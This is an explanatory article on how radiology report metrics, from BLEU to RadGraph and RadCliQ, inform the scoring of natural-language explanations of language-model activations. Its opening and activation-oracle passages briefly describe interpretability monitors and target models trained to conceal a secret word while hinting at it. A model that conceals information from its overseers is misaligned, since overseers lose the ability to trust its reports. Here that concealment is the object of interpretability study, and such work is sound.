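# What radiology report evaluation teaches about scoring natural language explanations of model activations

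## What do a radiology report and an explanation of an activation have in common?

Radiology report evaluation measures how well a written report describes a medical image. Much of it developed around AI systems that draft reports from chest X-rays, and researchers have moved from counting shared words to counting clinical errors. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, now has a similar scoring problem. Researchers have built language models that describe another language model's activations, or internal numbers, in English, and they need to measure how much of each description is true. Few papers connect the two fields, so most parallels between them are inferences rather than published findings.

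In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, increasingly worry that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of what happens inside it. Lindsey adds that this makes it more urgent to build better monitors that inspect the model's internal numbers directly. If such a monitor reports in prose, its users need to know how much of the prose to believe.

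### Reports written from chest X-rays

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray usually has three parts. The indication gives the reason for the examination, such as "cough and fever for three days". The findings section describes the image, for example a normal heart size, a patchy opacity in the right lower lung, and no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air leaked into the same space, which can collapse the lung). The impression gives the conclusion the referring doctor needs, perhaps "right lower lobe pneumonia".

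Each separate observation counts as one finding, whether it reports that something is present or absent. Absences matter because a doctor who suspects a collapsed lung wants the report to say so if there isn't one. Not everything in a report comes from the image. The indication comes from the patient's history, and the impression is partly a conclusion. For example, the radiologist sees an opacity and infers pneumonia from it.

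Much of the data for this field comes from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of anonymized chest X-rays and their reports from a Boston hospital. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviews fourteen systems, most of them trained on MIMIC-CXR, and puts the collection's size at about 300,000 pairs of image and report. The systems learn to imitate the radiologists' reports during training. Researchers then test a system by comparing its report, called the candidate report, with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, called the reference report.

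A report generator takes one or more images, sometimes with the indication or an earlier examination, and produces the findings, the impression or both. Usually, an image encoder divides each image into patches and converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A text decoder then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the image vectors and the text so far. MAIRA-1, a 2024 system in the review, connects an X-ray encoder to a general-purpose language model, Vicuna-7B, through a small adapter network that converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use. CXR-RePaiR, from 2021, instead selects existing sentences that best match the image.

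### Activations turned into prose

A language model also works on vectors. It splits its input into tokens, and each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation, which later layers use and modify. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. People want to read activations because they can contain much that the text never states, such as a guess at the user's occupation or at an upcoming word. The model under study is called the target model, and a language model that describes its activations is called a verbalizer.

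Before verbalizers, researchers mostly wrote short descriptions of single units. A unit may be a neuron, which adds one fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Or it may be a feature, an entry in a dictionary of directions that a separate algorithm extracts from many activations. Researchers collect the passages on which the unit fires hardest and have a person or a language model name what they share. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) gives a hand-picked example from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the description "Responds specifically to the token 'How'". The three strongest passages are all technical questions that open with that word, so "start of a technical question" would also fit them. But the unit also fires, less strongly, on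 a passage about promoting a fundraising campaign, which supports the "How" label.

Labels of this kind describe one unit across many texts, so they can be used to predict when it will fire. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire has produced automated descriptions of neurons that predict their behaviour. An explanation of an activation, by contrast, covers one token in one text and is meant to describe whatever the vector holds at that point.

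The easiest way to get such an explanation requires no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a text and copies the vector at one token and one layer. It then starts a second run on a different prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaces the placeholder's vector at a chosen layer with the copied one. The text the model generates is the description. With vectors from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only then Alexander. *SelfIE* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) also patches a vector into an interpretation prompt.

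Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that, in their method, the layers after the patch keep computing and can add information that the vector did not contain. The second prompt includes none of the original text, so any information about that text must come through the vector, but the output shows only what this model can make of it.

Other researchers train the verbalizer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this approach as LatentQA, a term Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the task of answering open questions about activations. The training data pair activations with a question and a known answer. In a typical case, the assistant in a conversation is told to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer gets activations from that conversation and the question "What is the assistant's tone?", and the right answer is known from the instruction.

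Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this recipe. They added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets and a task of predicting up to twenty tokens before or after the stretch of text that the activations came from, for about a million examples altogether. An activation oracle receives a prompt with a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question. At each placeholder the oracle's own vector h becomes

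h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target model and ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector. The added part keeps the direction of v but takes the length of h, so activations from different layers arrive at the same relative strength. In one test, the target models had learned to drop hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle, given activations from prompts that did not contain the word, named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

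Training on questions requires somebody to already know the answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement with a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and it writes an explanation, usually a few short paragraphs with topic headings. The reconstructor keeps only the layers below the point where the activation was taken. It reads only the explanation and produces a vector. Training pushes this vector towards the original activation, without anyone supplying a correct explanation.

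An explanation can contain both striking and false details. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and explained the activation at the line break. The explanation mentioned a rabbit several times, although none had appeared in the text yet, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". But the explanation also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt.

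### How far the likeness goes

Both tasks turn a dense array of numbers into fluent prose, and a reader has to decide which statements the numbers support. MAIRA-1's adapter passes image vectors to a language model in much the same way that an injection formula passes activations to an oracle. Ghandeharioun and colleagues make a similar comparison when they count image captioning as a case of their framework, based on work by Merullo and colleagues (2022) that passed an image model's representations to a language model for captioning. Extending the comparison from captions to radiology reports is a small further inference.

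In both cases the writer is also a language model, which is probably the more important similarity. A language model has learned which sentences tend to follow which, so it can produce a likely sentence with little help from its input. "No pneumothorax" is true of most chest X-rays, so a generator could include it in every report and usually be right. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) describes the equivalent problem for activations. Suppose the target model has processed a text about a person named Alice, and the question is which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer may decode the country from the activation, or it may decode only the name and fill in the country from its own knowledge. If the two models have learned the same facts, the answer is the same either way. When Li and colleagues gave the models different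 knowledge, the answers often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that injecting the activation more strongly reduced invented detail. They guess that this is because language models tend to weight all tokens in a prompt roughly equally and are not used to a single token containing the whole answer.

Invented details like this are hard to spot because they fit the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. A radiology report that correctly identifies pneumonia but adds an effusion that isn't there would be wrong in much the same way, since the two often occur together.

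The similarity ends when someone has to check the text. A trained person can look at a chest X-ray, write a report without having seen the machine's, and settle a disagreement by pointing to the image. Two radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow, but both can see it. Nobody can tell by looking at an activation's 4,096 numbers that it encodes a rabbit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the NLA paper, explains that the researchers used a reconstructor because they didn't know what an activation encodes and so could not check an explanation directly.

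They do have the text that the target model was reading, but it is a poor equivalent of the radiologist's image. The rabbit was not in the text, so a check against the text would have marked the most interesting part of the explanation as false. A detail may also be in the text but leave no trace in the activation, and a verbalizer that guessed it would wrongly get credit for reading it from the activation.

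Radiologists also largely agree on what there is to report. Many of the systems in the review by Tran and colleagues are scored on the same list of fourteen labels. The closest equivalent for activations is a dictionary of features, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that a person or a model must interpret the entries themselves. They also found that NLA statements are often more specific than the features that might confirm them. Without an agreed list, it is also unclear how to count the items in an activation. "A rhyme is coming", "the rhyme is rabbit" and "this is comic verse" could be three items or one.

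### Errors and the statistics that summarize them

An unsupported claim is a statement that its source does not bear out. Papers also call it a hallucination, confabulation or false finding. An omission is something in the source that the text leaves out. Either is a significant error if it would change what the reader does next. A missed pneumothorax may leave a patient without a chest drain, while a missed old rib fracture usually changes nothing. Bauer and colleagues add vagueness, meaning output so generic that nothing could show it to be false. Such output can be useless even if it contains no unsupported claims.

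Suppose a reference report has six findings. A candidate report makes five statements. Four match the reference, and the fifth describes an effusion that the radiologist did not see. The candidate report therefore has one unsupported claim and two omissions.

- Precision is the share of the candidate's statements that are correct, here 4/5 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of the reference's findings that the candidate includes, here 4/6 ≈ 0.67.
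- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.73. It is high only when both are.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not be what the reader wants. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle guess secret words, and its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least 80% of them agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, with a precision of 94.3%. If recall means the share of all items answered correctly, it fell to about 18%, and F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Despite the lower F1, an auditor about to accuse a model of hiding something would surely use the filter.

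Recall is a deeper problem for activations because its denominator is the number of things the source contains, and nobody knows that number for an activation. Researchers can plant a known fact, as with the secret words, and check whether the verbalizer finds it, but this measures recall only for that fact.

The last statistic, Kendall's τ_b, concerns the scoring methods themselves. It measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement, and adjusts for ties. Suppose an expert counts the errors in four reports and an automatic metric grades the same four, where a higher grade means a better report.

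| Report | Errors found by the expert | Grade from the metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0.6 |

Four reports make six pairs. The expert and the metric order four of the pairs the same way and disagree on one, C and D. The expert ties the remaining pair, B and C. The formula subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides the result by √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. That gives (4 − 1)/√((6 − 1)(6 − 0)) = 3/√30, or about 0.55.

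The calculation needs an expert's ranking. A radiologist can produce one by comparing each report with its image, but a person ranking explanations of an activation has to judge them by something other than the activation.

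## Why do word-overlap scores misjudge radiology reports?

Most early scores for machine-written radiology reports came from machine translation and text summarization. They measure how many words, or sequences of words, a report shares with a reference report. A computer can score thousands of reports this way quickly and without a radiologist. But a report can share nearly all its words with the reference and still be wrong about the patient.

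### BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU, which IBM researchers developed for machine translation, is the best-known word-overlap metric. It is based on the idea that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. BLEU measures closeness in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate that repeats "effusion" four times gets credit for only one if the reference uses the word once.

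Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since a single correct word would score 1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the candidate in words, r is the length of the reference, and N is the length of the longest n-gram counted. BLEU-2 counts sequences of up to two words, and BLEU-4, the standard version, counts sequences of up to four. Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the score zero unless the software applies smoothing.

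*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed a family of overlap scores for summaries. ROUGE-L, which radiology papers often use, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two, and with equal weights the result is an F1 score. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, so counting shared pairs gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

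A reference report might read "small left pleural effusion". Candidate A is "small right pleural effusion", which puts the fluid on the wrong side. Three of its four words match (p₁ = 3/4), and so does one of its three word pairs, "pleural effusion" (p₂ = 1/3). The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-2 is √(3/4 · 1/3) = 0.5. Candidate B is "minor fluid at the left lung base", which is clumsy but correct. Only "left" matches, so p₁ = 1/7, p₂ = 0, and BLEU-2 is 0.

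Word-overlap scores handle negation even worse. If the reference is "no pleural effusion is seen" and the candidate drops the first word, the candidate asserts the opposite. Yet every n-gram in it occurs in the reference, so all the precisions equal 1. Only the brevity penalty for the missing word lowers the score, multiplying it by e^(1 − 5/4) ≈ 0.78. Even that reduction can disappear, because Papineni and colleagues compute the penalty over a whole test set, and an extra word in another report can offset the missing "no".

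| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small left pleural effusion | small right pleural effusion | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| small left pleural effusion | minor fluid at the left lung base | yes | 0 | 0.18 |
| no pleural effusion is seen | pleural effusion is seen | no | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| no pleural effusion is seen | the pleural spaces are clear | yes | 0 | 0.20 |

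In all four rows, the score depends on wording that a doctor would ignore. BLEU and ROUGE-L give "left" the same weight as "small", although getting "left" wrong could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side of the chest.

BLEU worked well for its original purpose. Papineni and colleagues had twenty people rate translations of fifty Chinese sentences by three systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings of the ten judges who spoke only English was 0.99. But the test compared translators across many sentences, so accidents of wording could average out. In *CIDEr*, a paper on scoring image captions, Vedantam and colleagues (2014) note that BLEU does poorly on individual sentences because longer n-grams rarely match. Scoring a single radiology report, which is what a doctor reads about a patient, is therefore harder for BLEU than comparing translators.

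### BERTScore

An obvious repair is to give credit for words that mean nearly the same thing. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, do this with embeddings, the vectors that a language model such as BERT assigns to words. These vectors depend on context, so "left" in "left lung" gets a different vector from "left" in "the patient left". BERTScore compares every token of the reference with every token of the candidate by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It then matches each token to its most similar counterpart:

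- Recall is the average, over the tokens of the reference, of each token's best similarity to any token of the candidate.
- Precision is the same average taken over the tokens of the candidate.
- The score is the F1 of the two.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it shares more words with the reference. BERTScore instead compares embeddings, which can capture that "imported" is close in meaning to "foreign". Across 363 translation and captioning systems, it agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did.

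It should help candidate B, since "fluid" is close to "effusion" and "minor" to "small". In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly note that "no evidence of collapsed lung" could score high against "no pneumothorax seen" even when BLEU is low. But they also warn that the metric may reward plausible but false statements.

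Candidate A shows why. "Left" and "right" appear in almost the same sentences, so a model that learns from context will probably give them similar vectors. Suppose their similarity is 0.9 and the three identical words score about 1. Then recall is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 ≈ 0.98, so the wrong report gets a nearly perfect score. Using embeddings reduces the penalty for opposites as well as for synonyms.

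Zhang and colleagues also offer the option of weighting words by rarity, where a word's weight is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. This makes sense for news articles but could make scores less accurate for radiology reports. If "no" occurs in 95% of the reference reports, its weight is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, while a word found in 1% of them gets 4.6. Leaving out a "no" would then barely lower the score.

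In *RadEval*, which presents a toolkit of many radiology metrics, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize both BERTScore and the n-gram scores as insensitive to clinical correctness.

### Stock sentences

Many chest X-rays show little wrong, and radiologists describe normal anatomy in fixed phrases. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical example, which reports a normal heart size, normal contours, "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and clear lungs. Even an abnormal report usually contains several such sentences, which can easily take up more words than the description of the abnormality.

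Word-overlap scores can rank a report that misses a serious finding above one that gets everything right. Suppose the reference report is "Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Nodule in right upper lobe." A generator that had learned only the stock phrases might write "Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Lungs are clear." This misses the nodule, which may be an early cancer. But ignoring punctuation, nine of its twelve words and eight of its eleven word pairs match the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is about 0.63 after the brevity penalty. Another candidate gives all the correct findings in different words: "Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. Pleural spaces clear. Right upper lobe nodule." It scores about 0.26.

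Researchers have long known about this inflation. *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018) reports BLEU for a model trained to describe fractures, calculated only on the 348 test images that showed one. Including the other images would have raised the score without showing any skill, because the model gave them a fixed "null" sentence identical to the reference.

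They also trained the same architecture twice, once on the radiologists' original sentences and once on simplified ones with a small vocabulary. On a scale of 0 to 100, the BLEU score for four-word sequences was 15.9 with the original sentences and 67.7 with the simplified ones. The researchers found this unsurprising, since simple sentences are easy to reproduce. A BLEU score therefore depends heavily on how uniform the references are, and a higher score on a more formulaic collection of reports is weak evidence of which system reads images better.

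Tran and colleagues note that most studies now add metrics of clinical accuracy, because language-based metrics often fail to capture it. These studies still report word-overlap scores, so it matters how misleading those scores can be.

### A test with six radiologists

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) ran the most influential test of these metrics, and their data are public as the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. The results below come from the study's 2022 preprint, which was later published in the journal *Patterns* in 2023.

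The researchers drew 50 studies at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, where a study is one patient's examination with its images and report. For each one, they searched the training portion, which holds about 185,000 studies, for the report that scored highest against the reference on each of four metrics: BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity (which compares the medical labels of the two reports), and RadGraph F1 (which compares clinical entities and the relations between them). This gave 200 candidate reports, four per study, all of them real reports about other patients. The comparison used only the impression section.

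Six board-certified radiologists then counted the errors in each candidate without knowing which metric had retrieved it. They judged whether each error was clinically significant and sorted it into one of six types:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier examination that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier examination

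The radiologists compared the candidates with the reference report, so an error here means a departure from what the first radiologist wrote.

This design tests each metric by its highest-scoring report among many thousands. If that report still contains serious errors, a high score from the metric can't guarantee a good report. The reports retrieved with BLEU averaged 0.607 significant false findings, against 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.300 for RadGraph F1. The significance tests treated each radiologist's count for each report as a separate data point, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are, since six readings of one report are not independent.

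The brevity penalty may partly explain BLEU's false findings. Suppose the reference is "low lung volumes and atelectasis with small left pleural effusion", where atelectasis is a partial collapse of lung tissue. A candidate that stops after "atelectasis" has one omission and no false statement. All its n-grams match, but it is half as long as the reference, so its BLEU-2 is e^(1 − 10/5) ≈ 0.37. Another candidate replaces "small left pleural effusion" with "small left apical pneumothorax". It omits the effusion and falsely reports a collapsed lung, but it is as long as the reference and scores 0.79, so a search for the highest BLEU would select it over the shorter candidate.

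BLEU did better on location, where the reports it retrieved averaged 0.087 significant errors, against 0.193 for those retrieved with CheXbert similarity. So word overlap does give some weight to "left" and "right", because using the wrong one loses a few matches. The differences between metrics on the other error types were not statistically significant.

The second analysis seems to contradict the first. The researchers ranked the reports by each metric and by the radiologists' total error counts, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ_b. BERTScore reached 0.500, RadGraph F1 0.463, BLEU 0.459 and CheXbert similarity 0.457. By this measure BLEU, which uses no medical knowledge, did about as well as two metrics that radiology researchers had designed to score radiology reports.

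Yu and colleagues also scored five existing report generators and a baseline that picked a random report from the training data. BLEU and RadGraph F1 placed all five generators above the baseline, while BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not. They therefore combined BLEU and RadGraph F1 into a new metric, RadCliQ, using a linear regression that predicts the number of errors. RadCliQ reached a τ_b of 0.522, but this figure may be too high because they fitted the regression to the same 200 reports. The version of RadCliQ that Tran and colleagues describe combines all four metrics.

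### Comparing reports on the same image

The main explanation is probably that a metric can rank reports on different patients correctly merely by separating easy patients from hard ones. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found this in *RadRef* while validating a metric that scores a report directly against the image. The τ_b values above pool all 200 reports, so most of the pairs they compare concern different patients. The most common impression in the training data is "No acute cardiopulmonary process", and a search for a match to that sentence will find an exact copy, with a perfect score and no errors. A long impression with several abnormalities has no exact copy, so its best match will have both a lower score and more errors.

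Four invented reports show the effect.

| Report | Image | Metric's score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | normal chest | 0.9 | 1 |
| X | normal chest | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y | several abnormalities | 0.3 | 5 |
| Z | several abnormalities | 0.2 | 4 |

For each image, the metric gives the report with more errors a higher score, so it ranks both same-image pairs incorrectly. But it ranks all four cross-image pairs correctly. Pooling the pairs gives four of six correct, or 67%, and a τ_b of 0.33. Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would think the metric had some ability to recognize a good report.

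In ReXVal, Schwartz and colleagues found that radiologists' error counts correlate with report length (τ_b = 0.546). This correlation is higher than the preprint's figure for any metric, including RadCliQ. So when reports on different patients are ranked together, a report's word count would predict its errors at least as well as a comparison with the reference.

They then compared only reports on the same image. A metric ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher score to the report in which the radiologists found fewer errors. Pairs it scores equally don't count, and guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs each metric ranked correctly, first for each of the two error types and then for their sum. It also gives τ_b for the sum.

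| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both | τ_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 45.1% | −0.093 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 0.004 |
| BERTScore | 56.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 0.134 |

BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L did no better than chance. BERTScore did slightly better than chance on the two error types combined, but not significantly better on either type alone. RadGraph F1 ranked 65.3% of pairs correctly. The same-image comparison puts RadGraph F1 first and BERTScore second, the reverse of their order in the pooled analysis.

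The preprint also used BLEU-2 and all six error types, whereas Schwartz and colleagues used BLEU-4 and two types in the *RadRef* paper. But when they calculated the pooled figure with their own method, BLEU-4 rose from 45.1% to 70.7%. Without ties, 70.7% would correspond to a τ_b of 2 × 0.707 − 1 ≈ 0.41, close to the preprint's 0.459. Pooling therefore accounts for most of BLEU's apparent success. It raised the score of every metric that relies on a reference report, by 7.1 to 25.6 percentage points.

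The same-image result also has weaknesses. It rests on at most 300 pairs, from fifty images with four reports each, which is a small sample. The dataset may also be unfair to BLEU, because one report in each group of four was chosen for having the highest BLEU-2 score in the training data. BLEU will always rank that report first or tied for first, and those reports contained many false findings. BLEU might do better on ordinary output from report generators. However, no report was chosen for a high ROUGE-L score, and ROUGE-L still did no better than chance.

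RadCliQ may have the same problem. Its regression, fitted to the pooled reports, gave BLEU slightly more weight than RadGraph F1 (−0.559 against −0.526, with both scores on the same scale). Some of BLEU's weight could reflect how difficult the patient's case was rather than how good the report was. This is an inference from the two studies, since neither refitted RadCliQ within images.

### Overlap scores for explanations of activations

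None of these studies scored explanations of activations, so the rest of this section is inference. The easiest mistake to carry over is the pooled comparison. Suppose researchers test an automatic score for a verbalizer by generating one explanation for each of 200 activations, and find that the score correlates well with human ratings. Some activations will come from simple passages with an obvious topic, and others from complicated arguments or code. The simple ones will tend to get better explanations, and probably higher scores. The correlation could therefore be high even if the score doesn't distinguish a good explanation of a given activation from a bad one.

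Researchers can fix this by collecting several explanations of the same activation, either from different verbalizers or from repeated runs of one, and counting how often the score and the human ratings agree on which of two explanations is better. They should also check how well length alone predicts the ratings, because a longer text has more room for both errors and accidental matches. Comparing explanations of the same activation shows only which one is better, so both could still be poor.

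String matching also needs a reference text, and there are two tempting substitutes for a reference report. One is a summary of the text the target model was reading. For the rhyming couplet, the summary would lack the planned rhyme, so an explanation that only repeated "carrot" would score higher than one that mentioned the rabbit. Even when the summary contains the right information, an overlap score would treat a paraphrase the way it treated candidate B. If a verbalizer tends to begin its explanations with the same few phrases about genre and tone, a summary in the same style will match those phrases whatever the activation contains.

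The other substitute is an expected answer. Suppose the target model has read about Alice, who is French, and the scoring program searches the verbalizer's output for the word "France". The output "Alice grew up in Lyon and has a French passport" fails the search, while "Alice is from somewhere other than France" passes. So does a list of twenty countries that includes France. Exact matching is much safer when the verbalizer must choose from a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, because the wording can't vary. Scoring a free description of an activation requires a method that can recognize paraphrases and detect negation.

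## What do structured labels and entity graphs fix, and what do they miss?

Structured-label agreement converts the reference and candidate reports into a standard form and compares the forms instead of the wording. Two reports that make the same medical claims should then match even if they are phrased differently. For chest X-rays, the standard form is usually either a checklist of common observations or a graph of medical terms and the relations between them.

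### Fourteen labels

The usual checklist comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which labeled 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital to train image classifiers. The checklist has 14 observations, chosen for their frequency in reports and their clinical relevance. Twelve are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and central chest), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), lung lesion, lung opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormality, and fracture. The other two are support devices and "no finding".

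Their program, the CheXpert labeler, assigns these labels by rules:

1. It searches the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention, checking for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again. A mention that triggers no rule counts as present. The order matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains "exclude", which the negation rules would treat as a denial. The first check catches the phrase and marks it uncertain.
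3. It combines the mentions. One present mention makes the observation present for the whole report. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negated mention makes it absent. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank.

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a BERT language model with 14 output layers, one per observation. They trained it on the rule-based labels and then on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, plus paraphrases made by machine-translating those reports into German and back. On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, its labels had an average F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for the CheXpert labeler and 0.805 for a radiologist compared with a colleague. Even a version trained only on the CheXpert labeler's output avoided some of that labeler's mistakes. In "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", the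 labeler marked the fracture as present, while this version marked it absent.

Those figures measure the labeler. To score a report generator, researchers run the labeler on each generated report and its reference, treat the reference's labels as correct, and calculate F1 over the whole test set. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each observation, so every observation counts equally. Micro-averaged F1 is calculated from the total correct, false and missed labels across all observations, so common observations dominate.

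Suppose that 40 of 100 reference reports mention an effusion and 4 mention a fracture, which is close to their shares in the CheXpert data. A generator reports 36 of the effusions, invents 4 more, and never reports a fracture. Its F1 is 0.90 for effusion and 0 for fracture. The macro average is 0.45, but the micro average is 2 × 36/(2 × 36 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.86, and a reader who saw only the micro average would not guess that the generator misses every fracture.

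Researchers don't always state which average their published scores use. In the studies Tran and colleagues reviewed, some researchers report F1 over all 14 observations, and others also report it for five common ones. The choice of labeler also varies between CheXpert and CheXbert. For CXR-RePaiR, the review gives an F1 of about 0.54 in one place and 0.274 on MIMIC-CXR in another.

CheXbert similarity, which scores each pair of reports separately, also has more than one definition. Yu and colleagues define it on their dataset page as the cosine similarity of the vectors that CheXbert computes internally. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) instead compares vectors of the 14 labels.

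### Entities and relations

A list of 14 conditions limits how much information anyone can extract from a report, as Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, point out. Their scheme marks the report's own terms instead. Each term, or entity, is either anatomy or an observation, and each observation is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three kinds of relation connect the entities:

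- "Modify" links a term to another that it qualifies, such as "small" to "effusion".
- "Located at" links an observation to a part of the body.
- "Suggestive of" links an observation to one that the radiologist infers from it, such as an opacity to pneumonia.

Radiologists marked up 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in this way, and Jain and colleagues trained a model on them to extract the graph automatically.

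The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how RadGraph F1 compares two such graphs. Two entities match if they have the same text and type. Two relations match if they have the same type and connect matching entities. The score is the average of the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations.

In the scheme, "small left pleural effusion" has four entities: the observations "small" and "effusion", both labeled present, and the anatomy terms "left" and "pleural". It has three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". In the candidate "small right pleural effusion", three of the four entities and two of the three relations match, so RadGraph F1 is (0.75 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.71.

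The table shows both methods applied to the examples from the word-overlap section and to a new one in the third row. The graphs were made by hand using the rules, and the trained extractor might divide a phrase differently.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | Effusion label | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small left pleural effusion | small right pleural effusion | no | same | 0.71 |
| small left pleural effusion | minor fluid at the left lung base | yes | same | 0.11 |
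| small left pleural effusion | minor left pleural effusion | yes | same | 0.71 |
| no pleural effusion is seen | pleural effusion is seen | no | different | 0.25 |
| no pleural effusion is seen | the pleural spaces are clear | yes | same | 0.20 |

Labels correct the scoring of both the paraphrases and the missing "no", provided the labeler treats fluid at the lung base as an effusion and a blank counts as absent. But the report with the wrong side still gets full credit, because the checklist doesn't record "left" or "right".

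The graph records the side, so naming the wrong side lowers the score. But replacing "small" with "minor" lowers it by the same amount, and the correct paraphrase in the second row scores almost zero. Entity matching still depends on wording, although it ignores words with no medical content.

### RadCliQ

RadCliQ, the regression that Yu and colleagues fitted to radiologists' error counts, has this form:

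predicted errors = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Each z is one metric's score, rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In the first version, which used BLEU and RadGraph F1, b₀ was 1.642, so a report with average scores on both gets a prediction of 1.64 errors. With the weights given earlier, a report one standard deviation above average on both gets a prediction of 0.56 errors. Lower scores are better, so some leaderboards show 1/RadCliQ.

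Later descriptions of RadCliQ, including the one in *RadEval*, add BERTScore and CheXbert similarity. *RadEval* also describes composite scores like RadCliQ as hard to replicate. In a May 2023 code release, the software's maintainer, rajpurkarlab (2023), switched the calculation to "RadCliQ-v1". RadCliQ scores in two papers may therefore come from different formulas.

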